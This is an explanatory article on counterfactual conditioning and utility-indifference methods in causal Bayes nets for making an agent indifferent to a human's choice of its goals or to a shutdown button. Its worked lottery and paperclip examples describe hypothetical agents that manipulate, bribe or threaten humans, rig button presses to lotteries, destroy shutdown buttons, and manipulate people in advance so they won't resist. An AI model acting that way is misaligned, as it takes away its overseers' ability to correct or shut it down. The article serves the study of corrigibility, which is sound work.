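# Counterfactual conditioning in causal Bayes nets: making an agent indifferent to influencing a human choice

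## Why would an agent interfere with a choice about its own goals?

Counterfactual conditioning is a proposed AI safety method for making an agent that gains nothing by influencing a human's decision about the agent's own goals. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, described it in 2016 as "stratified indifference". The agent works out what the human would have decided if the agent had taken a fixed default action, usually doing nothing, and judges its real options by that hypothetical decision. It does this using a causal Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached.

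The problem arises for any agent whose goal depends on a human and whose actions can reach that human. Suppose the agent will maximise one of two utility functions, u or v. A utility function gives each possible course of the world a number, higher for better, and an agent that maximises expected utility takes the action for which the probability-weighted average of these numbers is highest. Write H for the human choice, which takes the value u or v. The agent acts before the human decides, and the obvious goal to give it is

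W = I_u·u + I_v·v,

where I_u is 1 if the human chooses u and 0 otherwise, and I_v = 1 − I_u. In any one course of events only one of the two terms counts, the one for the function that the human picked.

Before the choice, though, the agent has to work with the expectation of W. Let p be the probability that the human picks u, x the expected value of u in the cases where the human picks u, and y the expected value of v in the cases where the human picks v. Then

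expected W = p·x + (1 − p)·y.

If an action raises p by some amount without changing x or y, it changes expected W by that amount times (x − y). Unless x and y are equal, the agent does better by pushing the human towards whichever function will score higher. The comparison between x and y is also rather arbitrary. Adding 100 to v in every possible world doesn't change v's rankings, so a pure v-maximiser would behave the same, but a W-maximiser would gain a strong reason to secure the choice of v.

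*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the incentive with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1. The child then learns nothing by asking, and the choice of which parent to ask determines the career.

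An agent can also have an incentive not to ask at all. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that gives equal weight to valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask its programmers which of the two values is right. If it thinks both answers are equally likely, the paper's formula makes asking worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Going ahead without asking is worth 1.5 (three deaths at half weight), so the agent asks. But if it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, so it doesn't ask and causes the three deaths. Armstrong also lists ways a capable agent might get the answer it prefers, including leading questions, asking people when they are tired, bribes, threats and seizing the communication channel.

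W is a simple case of what Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call a compound reward. They require that the agent be unable to change the probability of the events that select the reward. To show what happens otherwise, they describe a robot at a concert venue that hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks. At the door, it loses 1 if it asks for identification, and it loses 1 if a human spot check, which happens 1% of the time, finds that it got a wristband wrong. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone who doesn't. A customer's appearance correctly indicates their age two times in three.

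With only the door rewards, the robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough, and with only the bar rewards, it serves people who have wristbands. The venue wants both behaviors. But when the two sets of rewards are added together, the robot gives everyone a wristband. If a customer looks underage, refusing the wristband earns an average reward of 0, while giving one earns about 0.99, because the robot is penalized in one case out of 150 and sells a drink in all the others.

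### The wish for indifference

Armstrong had been working on a remedy for this kind of incentive for some years before 2016. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign of defection. The AI can still defect, but it must first get control of the explosives or the person. If the AI valued its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful defection, taking control of the detonator would be an extra step that could go wrong and would gain it nothing, so an AI that did defect would most likely leave the detonator alone.

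The note defines an agent as indifferent between two non-overlapping sets of possible worlds if its expected utility is the same given either set. Moving probability from one set to the other, while keeping their combined probability fixed, then makes no difference to the agent. In the notation above, this is the condition x = y.

Armstrong achieves this equality by correcting the utility function. Among worlds that share the same history up to some event, such as the explosion, he adjusts the utility of each world where the event happens, subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds where it does not. If the averages are 2 with the explosion and 9 without it, every world with an explosion gets 7 extra. The method was attractive because the programmers need not understand the original utility function to use it. However, if the agent becomes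 certain that the event will happen, it has to compute an average over impossible worlds, which is zero divided by zero. Armstrong therefore preferred to base the correction on something like a quantum measurement, whose outcome the agent could not foresee.

The same wish extends from explosions to shutdown buttons and changes of goal. Armstrong and three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a report on "corrigibility", their word for an AI system's cooperation with its makers' attempts to correct it. The abstract, in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), describes a search for utility functions that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, generalises this to the "switch problem" of moving an AI from one utility function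 to another at the press of a button. It also requires the AI to want to preserve the button and its effect, and it calls the problem open.

### Causal Bayes nets

Stating exactly what an action can and cannot change takes some machinery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces it with a gas grill. Four facts come from outside the model: whether the gas is on the line, where the knob stands (from 0 for off to 3 for high), whether someone presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. Three equations supply the rest:

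- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. Gas level and Igniter are the parents of Flame. A variable's descendants are the variables you can reach from it by following the arrows forwards, so Flame and Meat cooked are descendants of Gas level, while Igniter is a non-descendant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts every variable as a descendant of itself, which is useful here because it keeps an agent's action out of the list of that action's non-descendants. Variables with no causes inside the model, such as the position of the knob, are exogenous.

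Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, which overrides its equation and leaves the others in force. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3 and the igniter is pressed, so the flame is high. If someone then forces the flame to a low setting by other means, Flame = 1 replaces the equation for Flame and the meat comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3. This intervention is usually written do(Flame = 1).

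Probability comes in through the exogenous variables. Give them a probability distribution, and the equations turn it into a distribution over everything else. A causal Bayes net keeps the graph and the probabilities but does without the exact equations: for each variable it records only how probable each value is given the values of the parents. The probability of a complete assignment of values is the product of these terms,

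P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

Many graphs can represent the same distribution in this way. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (Lattimore and Ong, 2018) defines a graph as causal if an arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first can be expected to affect the second, while intervening on the second will not affect the first.

Learning the value of a variable can therefore lead to very different probabilities than setting it. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency with probability 0.2. The deficiency raises the probability that she grabs a banana on the way to work from 0.1 to 0.9, and it also raises the probability of a migraine from 0.1 to 0.9. Bananas do not cause migraines, but seeing Cheryl eat one is evidence that she has the deficiency. The probability of a banana is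 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the probability of the deficiency given a banana is 0.18/0.26, about 0.69, and the probability of a migraine given a banana is about 0.65. If someone instead hands Cheryl a banana regardless of her state, this removes the arrow from the deficiency to the banana. The probability of the deficiency stays at 0.2, and the probability of a migraine stays at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

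This difference changes which action has the higher expected utility. Suppose a banana is worth 1 to Cheryl and a migraine −20. Evidential decision theory uses the conditional probabilities, which give eating an expected utility of about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she should abstain. Causal decision theory uses the interventional probabilities, which give eating −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should eat the banana. The expected utilities in the rest of this section treat the agent's action as an intervention.

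One fact about interventions matters more than any other for what follows: an intervention on A leaves the joint distribution of all the non-descendants of A exactly as it was. The reason lies in the product formula. A parent of a non-descendant must itself be a non-descendant, because if A could reach the parent it could reach the child as well. The terms for the non-descendants therefore mention only one another. Intervening on A replaces the term for A and touches none of theirs. If N stands for all the non-descendants together, then

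P(N | do(A = a)) = P(N) for every action a.

Conditioning on a variable, unlike intervening on it, can change the probability of its non-descendants. For example, seeing the banana raised the probability of a potassium deficiency, a non-descendant of the banana, from 0.2 to 0.69.

People's intuitions do not always follow this rule of the formalism. In *Effects of Fact Mutability in the Interpretation of Counterfactuals*, Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann tested it on 36 undergraduates. In one scenario, ball A makes ball B move, ball B makes ball C move, and all three have moved. The students were asked whether A would still have moved if B had not, and their average answer was about 4 on a scale from 0 (definitely no) to 10 (definitely yes). Treating B's failure to move as an intervention gives an answer of 10.

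### The lottery

In Armstrong's 2016 example, an agent holds a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. A human will later choose between the functions u and v. The agent's successor, meaning the same agent after the choice, will maximise whichever function the human chose. If the ticket has won, the successor can use the money to raise the chosen function to 1. Without such an investment, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5.

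The causal graph needs a variable A for the agent's action, L for the result of the draw and H for the human choice. A and L are both parents of H, and the final values of u and v depend on L and H. The default action, ∅, is to leave the human alone, and under it the human picks u or v with probability one half each, whatever the draw. The arrow from L to H is there because another action can make the choice depend on the draw. The agent has four options:

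- ∅: the human chooses freely.
- Force u: the human chooses u for certain.
- Force v: the human chooses v for certain.
- "u if and only if the ticket wins": the agent arranges matters so that the human chooses u after a win and v after a loss.

Under the first three actions, if the human chooses u, its final value is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.1. If the human chooses v, its final value is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.55. Under the fourth action, u is chosen only in the winning cases, where its value is 1, and v only in the losing cases, where its value is 0.5.

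| Action | Probability that H = u | Expected u when H = u | Expected v when H = v | Expected W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Force u | 1 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| Force v | 0 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| u if and only if the ticket wins | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Armstrong's text also contains the figure 0.525, which is easy to confuse with 0.55. It is the expectation of v under ∅ over all cases, including those in which the human picks u and v stays at 0.5: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. Expected W uses 0.55, the expectation of v given that the human chooses v.

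An ordinary maximiser of W will interfere with the human's choice, because forcing v raises its expected utility by 0.225 over the default. This gain is the 0.5 probability moved from u to v, multiplied by the 0.45 difference between their values. L is a non-descendant of A, so the ticket wins with probability 0.1 under all four actions. Expected utility therefore varies from 0.1 to 0.55 only because of the agent's effect on H.

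No influence over H could raise the expected value of W above 0.55, since W can reach at most 1 after a win and 0.5 after a loss. Forcing v and tying the choice to the draw both reach that maximum, so the ordinary agent has no preference between them. Forcing v changes only the probabilities of the two choices and leaves the expected value of v, when the human chooses it, at 0.55. Tying the choice to the draw also changes which draws go with which choice, so that u, which would usually end at 0, is worth 1 whenever the human chooses it.

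## Why is it not enough to condition on the choice and hold its probability fixed?

An ordinary maximiser of W interferes in the lottery because it can move probability from u, the function with the lower expected score, to v. A natural remedy is to stop the agent from counting that movement. The programmers fix two weights in advance, q(u) and q(v), which add up to 1, and the agent uses them in place of the real probabilities of the human's choice. The value of an action a is then

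value(a) = q(u)·E[u | a, H = u] + q(v)·E[v | a, H = v],

where E[u | a, H = u] is the expected value of u, after action a, in the cases where the human picks u. Armstrong calls this the evidential counterfactual. The agent takes each possible choice as a piece of evidence, works out what the world is probably like if the human makes that choice, and averages the results with weights that it cannot change.

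For many actions, the rule removes the agent's incentive to influence the choice. Let both weights be 0.5, the probability of each choice under the default action ∅. The default is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325, as before. Suppose the agent could also talk the human into choosing v with probability 0.99, regardless of the draw. This would raise expected W to about 0.55. But it would not change expected W given either choice, so its value under the new rule is still 0.325, the same as the default's.

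The rule assigns no value to forcing either choice when the agent has complete control over the human. If the agent forces v, the human never picks u, so E[u | force v, H = u] is zero divided by zero. The same problem arises if the agent forces u. Armstrong's 2010 correction also had this problem with impossible worlds.

It does give a value to the agent's fourth option, "u if and only if the ticket wins". Under this action, u is worth 1 whenever the human picks u, and v is worth 0.5 whenever the human picks v, so the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This is more than twice the value of the default and well above 0.55, the highest expected W that any action can achieve.

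### Infinite improbability drives

The excess comes from the ticket. Under ∅ the human's choice carries no news about the draw, and the probability of a win is 0.1 whichever function the human picks. When the agent ties the choice to the draw, the human picks u only after a win. Conditioning on H = u then makes a win certain, much as seeing Cheryl eat a banana made a potassium deficiency likely. The agent gives this case a weight of 0.5, although it happens only one time in ten. In effect, it calculates as if the ticket won with probability

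q(u)·P(win | a, H = u) + q(v)·P(win | a, H = v) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

An action can't change the real probability of a win, which is 0.1, but it can change how the choice depends on the draw, and so change the probability of a win given each choice. If the agent averaged those two probabilities using the real probabilities of the choices as weights, it would get 0.1, but it uses fixed weights and gets a different number.

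*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* presents the same rule in a more general form. An AI picks an action a, which affects an outcome c partly through a variable b that the AI should not try to influence. The rule replaces P(b | a, e), the probability of b given the action and the background evidence e, with P(b | e). The note compares this to cutting the link between the action and b in a Bayes net. However, the link still affects the AI's prediction of the outcome, P(c | a, b, e), which depends on whatever the action did to connect b with other events.

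The 0.75 does not depend on the lottery's odds. With a one-in-a-million ticket, tying the choice to the draw is still worth 0.75, while the default is worth only about 0.25. The plan's advantage therefore grows from 0.425 to about 0.5 as winning becomes less likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called this kind of plan an "infinite improbability drive", after a spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy. Benja Fallenstein was using the name by 2014. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite Fallenstein for the wider point that an agent will manipulate the events that select its reward if it can.

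The agent can do slightly better than 0.75 by making the human choose u after only a small fraction of the wins, and v the rest of the time. Then u is still worth 1 whenever the human picks it, and v keeps almost its full average of 0.55, so the value approaches 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775. In practice this plan is nearly identical to forcing v, the action for which the rule defines no value.

Fixed weights can also make the agent prefer plans that are bad by its own original standard. Take the reverse arrangement, in which the human chooses u if and only if the ticket loses. After a loss the human picks u, which stays at 0, and after a win the human picks v, which rises to 1. Expected W is 0.1, as low as for forcing u. Under fixed weights this plan is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent prefers it to leaving the human alone.

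A comment added to *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* three years later describes the same problem for a shutdown button. The AI enters a lottery and arranges for someone to press the button if it doesn't win. The fixed weight on "unpressed" stays the same, but an unpressed button now means a winning ticket. The comment overstates the result when it claims that great outcomes become almost certain whether or not anyone presses the button, since a press now nearly always means a losing ticket. The probabilities of winning given a press and given no press must average out to the real probability of winning, so for a rare prize they can't both be close to 1. But the plan still works if only one of them is high, provided that the fixed weight on that case is substantial.

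### Compensating the agent

Another way to make the agent indifferent is to pay it for any loss that the human's choice causes. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, suggests that all the indifference methods are corrective payments of this kind. Suppose that an agent has reward R₀ and follows policy π₀, a policy being a rule for choosing actions, and that its designers want to switch it to reward R₁ and policy π₁. To keep the agent from resisting or causing the switch, they pay it

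V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁),

where V is the agent's own estimate of the reward it can expect. Armstrong uses this to explain why some learning agents are already safe to interrupt. "Off-policy" agents estimate the value of actions in a way that does not depend on the policy they are following. If an interruption changes only their policy and leaves their reward alone, the two terms are equal and the payment is zero.

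In the lottery, the payment works as follows. The agent receives u if the human picks u. If the human picks v, it receives v plus a correction of x − y, where x is E[u | a, H = u] and y is E[v | a, H = v]. With p as the probability that the human picks u, the expected total is

p·x + (1 − p)·(y + x − y) = x.

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing from changing p alone. But the agent now maximises only x, which still depends on its action, so it behaves as if the human were certain to choose u. Under ∅, x is 0.1. If the agent ties the choice of u to a winning ticket, x is 1. The ticket loses nine times out of ten, and the human then picks v, which reaches only 0.5, but the compensation of 1 − 0.5 makes up the difference. Compensation therefore makes the improbability drive more attractive than fixed weights do.

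"Corrigibility", by Armstrong and three MIRI co-authors, includes a correction of this form, with v as the function that tells the agent to shut down. The agent acts as if nobody will press the button, so it can gain by buying a lottery ticket and building a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Armstrong's 2010 version does not reward this plan. If the draw happens before the random event that version relies on, the ticket has the same result in all the worlds being compared. Both this protection and the causal counterfactual, in which something outside the human's control sets the choice, depend on an event that the agent cannot influence.

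Compensation can also leave the agent with a motive to avoid the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines this for robots that try to serve a human whose reward function they don't fully know. When the robot shuts down, it receives the reward it would have expected had it stayed on. The paper finds that this does not necessarily remove the incentive to avoid the states in which the button matters, or to become an agent that has no button. The version it tests also fails to make the robot preserve its shutdown behaviour in any subagents it builds.

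### Where the weights come from

With fixed weights, the designers must decide how to choose q, even when there is no lottery. *A brief note* requires P(b | e), the probability of a button press without reference to the agent's action. Because the press depends on the action, this probability requires a second distribution over actions, which the agent does not optimise.

One commenter objects that such a distribution need not resemble what the AI actually does. Suppose the second distribution consists of random actions, and humans see no reason to shut down an AI that acts at random. The AI will then be confident that nobody will press the button, so it will spend no resources on checking the button, even if its actual behaviour is about to make someone press it.

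Another commenter proposes updating the weights at each step. The AI would take account of everything it has done and observed so far, and treat only its current action as random. Once it had done something that might lead to a shutdown, it would start to check the button. Someone points out in reply that the AI would also need an assumed policy for all its later steps, because whether the button is pressed may depend on those too.

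The reply also raises a concern about reflective stability, which means that an agent does not want to replace its own decision rule. Suppose the AI's weight on a press is 0.5 today and tomorrow's evidence will move it to 0.1 or 0.9. Today's calculation treats the press as independent of everything the AI does and of what it will see as a result, so it implies that a successor that changes the weight tomorrow is making a mistake. The AI may therefore want to modify itself so that the weight stays at 0.5 whatever happens.

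### Olah and Taylor's fixed point

The AI researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed taking the weights from the agent's own behaviour, an idea that Olah had and Taylor helped to formalise. Their example in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* is an AI that seeks a large reward signal and could get one by rewriting the program that computes it. If the AI ignores any effect that passes through the program's source code, it has no incentive to rewrite the program.

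Let B be the variable whose influence the AI should ignore, C the outcome and U(C) its utility. Let d be the probabilities with which the AI takes its various actions. The AI evaluates an alternative set of probabilities, d′, in four steps:

1. Draw an action A from d.
2. Draw a value of B from P(B | do(A)), its distribution after that action.
3. Draw a second action, A′, from d′.
4. Draw the outcome C from P(C | do(A′), do(B)), with B set to the value from step 2.

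The average of U(C) over all these draws is v_d(d′). The distribution d is optimal if no alternative d′ gives v_d(d′) > v_d(d). The AI's behaviour must therefore be a best response to the button presses it causes, while the AI treats those presses as fixed. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a d exists.

The rule differs from the evidential counterfactual in its last step, where the AI sets B instead of conditioning on it. Setting B gives no information about a lottery, so the ticket keeps its real probability of winning and the improbability drive does not work.

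Taylor and Olah illustrate the rule with a game in which the AI has four actions. If nobody presses the shutdown button, utility is the number of paperclips the AI makes. If someone presses it, utility depends on how promptly the AI shuts down.

| Action | Does a press follow? | Utility without a press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
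| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

Let b be the probability of a press under the AI's own distribution d. Since the AI treats b as fixed, shutting down at once is worth 10b, pressing the button 5b, making 10 paperclips 10(1 − b), and destroying the button 9(1 − b). If b is above one half, shutting down at once is the only best action. But an AI that always does this never causes a press, so b would be 0, a contradiction. If b is below one half, making 10 paperclips is the only best action, and it always causes a press, so b would be 1, which is also a contradiction. This leaves b = ½. Shutting down at once and making 10 paperclips are then both worth 5, while pressing the button is worth 2.5 and destroying it 4.5. Of the two best actions, only making paperclips leads to a press, so the AI must choose it exactly half the time and shut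 down at once the other half to keep b at one half.

The AI therefore neither presses nor destroys the button, whereas an ordinary maximiser would destroy it for a utility of 9. But under the mixture, the button is pressed after the AI makes paperclips and not pressed after it shuts down. The AI gets a utility of 0 either way, even though it calculated an expected utility of 5. The weights match its behaviour on average, but the button ends up in the wrong state for each action it takes.

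A reader's comment gives a simpler example of the same gap. An AI outputs 0 or 1, and an opponent copies the output. The AI scores 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 otherwise, so its real score is always 0. But if it outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability and treats the opponent's output as independent of its own, it calculates an expected score of 0.5, and no other policy gets a higher calculated score.

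Taylor and Olah also describe a ten-step game. At each step the AI can make a paperclip, shut down permanently, press the button or destroy it. The human presses the button, if it is intact, once there are 8 paperclips. Utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of steps the AI spends shut down if someone does. They suggest that the AI should make 7 paperclips half the time and 8 the other half, and calculate a utility of 5. Commenters point out that this is not an equilibrium, because the AI can see the button. It could make 8 paperclips, then shut down if the button has been pressed and keep making paperclips if it hasn't. If the button were still pressed half the time, this would give a utility of 6.

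In the corrected solution, the AI shuts down immediately with probability 4/9. With probability 5/9, it makes paperclips until it sees the human press the button, which happens after the eighth paperclip. Its calculated utility is 50/9 (about 5.6), but its real expected utility is 10/9 (about 1.1), because it earns points only for the last two steps of the runs in which the human presses the button. Taylor and Olah looked for a rule that would stop the AI from making extra paperclips after a press, but found none that was reflectively stable.

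### Shifting the weights

Armstrong's own fix, which he calls "translation", lets the agent keep accurate beliefs about the world, including about the human's choice, but adjusts how strongly that choice determines what the agent later maximises. Suppose a button press will give the agent the reward R₀, no press will give it R₁, and the two are equally likely. The agent then does something that raises the probability of a press to ¾. Under translation, a press now leads the agent to maximise R₀ with probability only ⅔, and R₁ otherwise. The overall probability of maximising R₀ is ¾ × ⅔ = ½, as it was at the start.

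In general, the agent calculates how much an action would change the expected weight on each function, then subtracts that amount from the resulting weights. If this would push a weight below 0 or above 1, Armstrong instead uses the permissible weights that have the right average and are closest to the shifted weights in expected squared distance. The agent can still learn, because an observation may change the weights a great deal as long as the change the agent expects its own action to cause is zero.

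In the lottery, translation removes the agent's reason to force the choice. If the agent forces v, the correction still makes its successor maximise u half the time, and the expected value is 0.325, the same as under ∅. Forcing u has the same result.

The fourth action takes more work. If the human chooses u if and only if the ticket wins, the expected weight on u falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The simple correction adds 0.4 to the weight on u in both cases, making it 1.4 after a win and 0.4 after a loss. Since 1.4 is too high, the weight after a win stays at 1. The weight after a loss must then be 0.4/0.9, about 0.444, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.5. After a loss, the successor maximises u with probability 0.444, which yields 0, and v with probability 0.556, which yields 0.5. The expected value of the plan is

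0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.556 × 0.5 = 0.35.

This is higher than the 0.325 of the default, so a small incentive to interfere remains.

| Action | Expected W | Fixed weights | Compensation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Force u | 0.1 | undefined | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Force v | 0.55 | undefined | undefined | 0.325 |
| u if and only if the ticket wins | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.35 |

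Translation still lets the agent gain by tying the choice to a lottery, although Armstrong argued that it does not. He showed that if the agent ties the choice to a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the expected weights on the two functions remain one half each. But the agent's expected utility also depends on which weights go with which draws. After a win, it doesn't matter which function the successor maximises, but after a loss, only v is worth maximising. The agent therefore gains by putting weight on u in the winning cases, which leaves more weight on v for the losing ones.

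Under translation, the gain is still limited by the ticket's probability of winning, r. If r is at most one half, the plan is worth 0.25 + r and the default is worth 0.25 + 0.75r, so the gain is 0.25r. That is 0.025 in the lottery and negligible for a one-in-a-million ticket. With fixed weights, by contrast, the gain grew as the ticket became less likely to win.

Armstrong also considered allowing weights outside 0 to 1, which is simpler to calculate but makes matters worse here. After a win the successor would maximise 1.4u − 0.4v, and after a loss 0.4u + 0.6v. If v stays at 0.5 in both cases, the plan is worth 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.39. The negative weight also gives the successor a reason to push v as low as it can.

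Translation also has a drawback for the human, because the successor may not maximise the function that the human chose. Armstrong acknowledged this but replied that an agent will usually get more reward when the humans agree with its goal, which discourages it from biasing their choice. He added that if it later manipulates them into agreement, it is on average only undoing its own earlier manipulation.

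Suppose the agent in the lottery makes the human choose u after every win and after 4/9 of the losses. The overall probability of u is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5, as under ∅. There is no bias for translation to correct, yet expected W is again 0.35, so the remaining incentive does not come from the limits on the weights. It remains because keeping the average weight on u at one half still lets the agent decide which draws go with which choice. Removing it would require the weight on u to stay at one half both after a win and after a loss.

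## What goes wrong if the agent imagines the choice being set from outside?

Fixed weights failed in the lottery because conditioning on H = u could tell the agent something about the ticket. The causal counterfactual keeps the fixed weights but replaces the conditioning with an intervention:

value(a) = q(u)·E[u | do(A = a), do(H = u)] + q(v)·E[v | do(A = a), do(H = v)].

To evaluate an action, the agent imagines taking it. It then imagines that something unconnected to the rest of the world sets the human's choice to u, and works out the expected value of u. It does the same for v and averages the two results.

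In the lottery, setting H cuts the arrows into it from the agent's action and the draw. The ticket still wins with probability 0.1, so u averages 0.1 when H is set to u, and v averages 0.55 when H is set to v. With weights of one half, each of the four actions is worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325. Tying the choice to the draw gains the agent nothing, because setting H overrides that link. The value of forcing v is also now defined, because the agent can imagine H = u even if the human would never pick u.

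The agent ignores only the effects of its actions that pass through H. If it could buy a second ticket that raised the probability of a win to 0.2, the value would rise to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, so it would buy the ticket.

The names of these methods can be confusing. In *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, Armstrong blames a "causal" counterfactual for infinite improbability drives. A commenter on *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* points out that these drives exploit the evidential counterfactual, and that the causal one does not have the problem.

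### A loaded die

Jessica Taylor described a physical mechanism that would give an agent this kind of goal. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call her method "causal indifference". Suppose an AI should maximise u if nobody presses a button and v if someone does. For example, v might reward the AI for shutting down. A hidden three-sided die, heavily loaded towards one side, has these results:

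- With a very small probability ε, a hidden mechanism jams the button so that nobody can press it.
- With the same probability ε, another mechanism pushes the button down.
- Otherwise neither mechanism acts, and the button responds normally to whoever pushes it.

The AI can see the button but not the die. It receives q·u if the button jams, (1 − q)·v if the mechanism pushes it down, and 0 in the ordinary case. Its expected utility is therefore

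ε·(q·E[u | do(no press)] + (1 − q)·E[v | do(press)]).

This is the causal counterfactual multiplied by ε, which doesn't change the ranking of any actions.

The AI responds to the button even though it gets no utility in almost all real cases. If it sees that nobody has pressed the button, its actions can affect its utility only if the button has jammed, so it maximises u. If it sees a press, its actions can affect its utility only if the mechanism pressed the button, so it maximises v. Before it knows the state of the button, it gathers resources that would be useful for either goal and puts off important decisions. It has no reason to press or guard the button, because physical force on the button makes no difference in the cases where its actions can affect its utility.

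The designers still have to choose q. With q close to 1, the AI behaves much like the compensated agent, which acts as if nobody will press the button. If q equals the actual probability that the button stays unpressed, given the AI's behaviour, the result is Olah and Taylor's fixed-point rule.

### Bad bets

Taylor found two problems with this design. The first is that the AI acts as if the state of the button had nothing to do with whether people want to press it, so someone with more ordinary beliefs can win money from the AI.

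For example, suppose the human in the lottery already prefers u or v, with probability one half each, and always chooses the preferred function. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers the agent a bet on whether the choice will match the preference. The agent loses 0.1 if they match and gains 0.2 if they don't, and these amounts count towards whichever function its successor maximises. Since the two always match, accepting the bet lowers expected W from 0.325 to 0.225.

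The agent evaluates the bet by setting H to u. This doesn't change its beliefs about the human's preference, so it still assigns probability one half to the human preferring v. Setting H to v likewise leaves a probability of one half that the human prefers u. The agent calculates that the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which would raise the value of its position from 0.325 to 0.375, so it accepts the bet and loses 0.1. At ten times the stakes, it would expect to gain 0.5 but would actually lose 1.

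An agent with Taylor's die can do this without any false beliefs. It cares only about the rare cases where a hidden mechanism acts, and in those cases the bet gains more than it loses on average. But in almost every real case, the agent loses the resources it was supposed to use for u or v.

### Preventing resistance

The second problem, which Taylor credits to Yudkowsky, is that people who try to press the button and find it jammed may try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The AI gives a weight of q to the cases where the button jams, so it has a reason to prepare for this reaction.

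Suppose there is a 30% chance that people will try to press the button, and that if it jams, they will bomb the AI, which reduces u from 10 to 2. The expected value of u in the jammed cases is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. Suppose also that the AI can manipulate people in advance so that they won't use bombs, but doing so lowers u by 1. The expected value of u in the jammed cases then rises to 9. If q is one half and the manipulation has no effect on v, the AI calculates a gain of 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. In reality, the button almost always works, so people would hardly ever have needed the bombs.

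The AI could also prevent the bombing by persuading people not to want to press the button. The intervention removes the AI's reason to influence the button but gives it a new reason to influence the people who might press it.

Designers could instruct people not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor considered this brittle and unrealistic. Armstrong had a similar concern about agents that are indifferent between successful and failed attempts to change their goals. After a failed attempt, people would repeat it, try to shut the AI down, or panic because something extremely improbable had happened.

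Taylor thought both problems arose because the AI ignores almost all of the real probability, which gives it a strange picture of how the button relates to people's intentions. She thought a method that didn't use a causal counterfactual would be better, but was unsure whether one existed.

### Armstrong and O'Rourke's version

Armstrong and O'Rourke define the causal counterfactual without requiring any particular mechanism. Let X be an event that the agent can influence, such as a button press. The agent should maximise the reward R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it doesn't. Its actual reward uses two substitute events, Y₀ and Y₁:

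I_{Y₀}·R₀ + I_{Y₁}·R₁,

where each I is the indicator of its event, or the event's probability if the agent's history doesn't settle it. The definition has four conditions:

- Y₀ and Y₁ are unriggable, meaning that the agent's policy can't change their probabilities.
- After any history, Y₁ is no more probable than X would be under the policy that makes X least likely. The same holds for Y₀ and the event that X doesn't happen.
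- Y₀ is independent of R₀, and Y₁ is independent of R₁.
- After any history, at least one of the two substitute events still has a probability above zero.

The second condition limits the agent's power over the button. If some policy could make a press impossible, Y₁ would need to have probability zero. In Taylor's design, the hidden mechanism would therefore have to be able to press the button even if the AI tried to destroy it.

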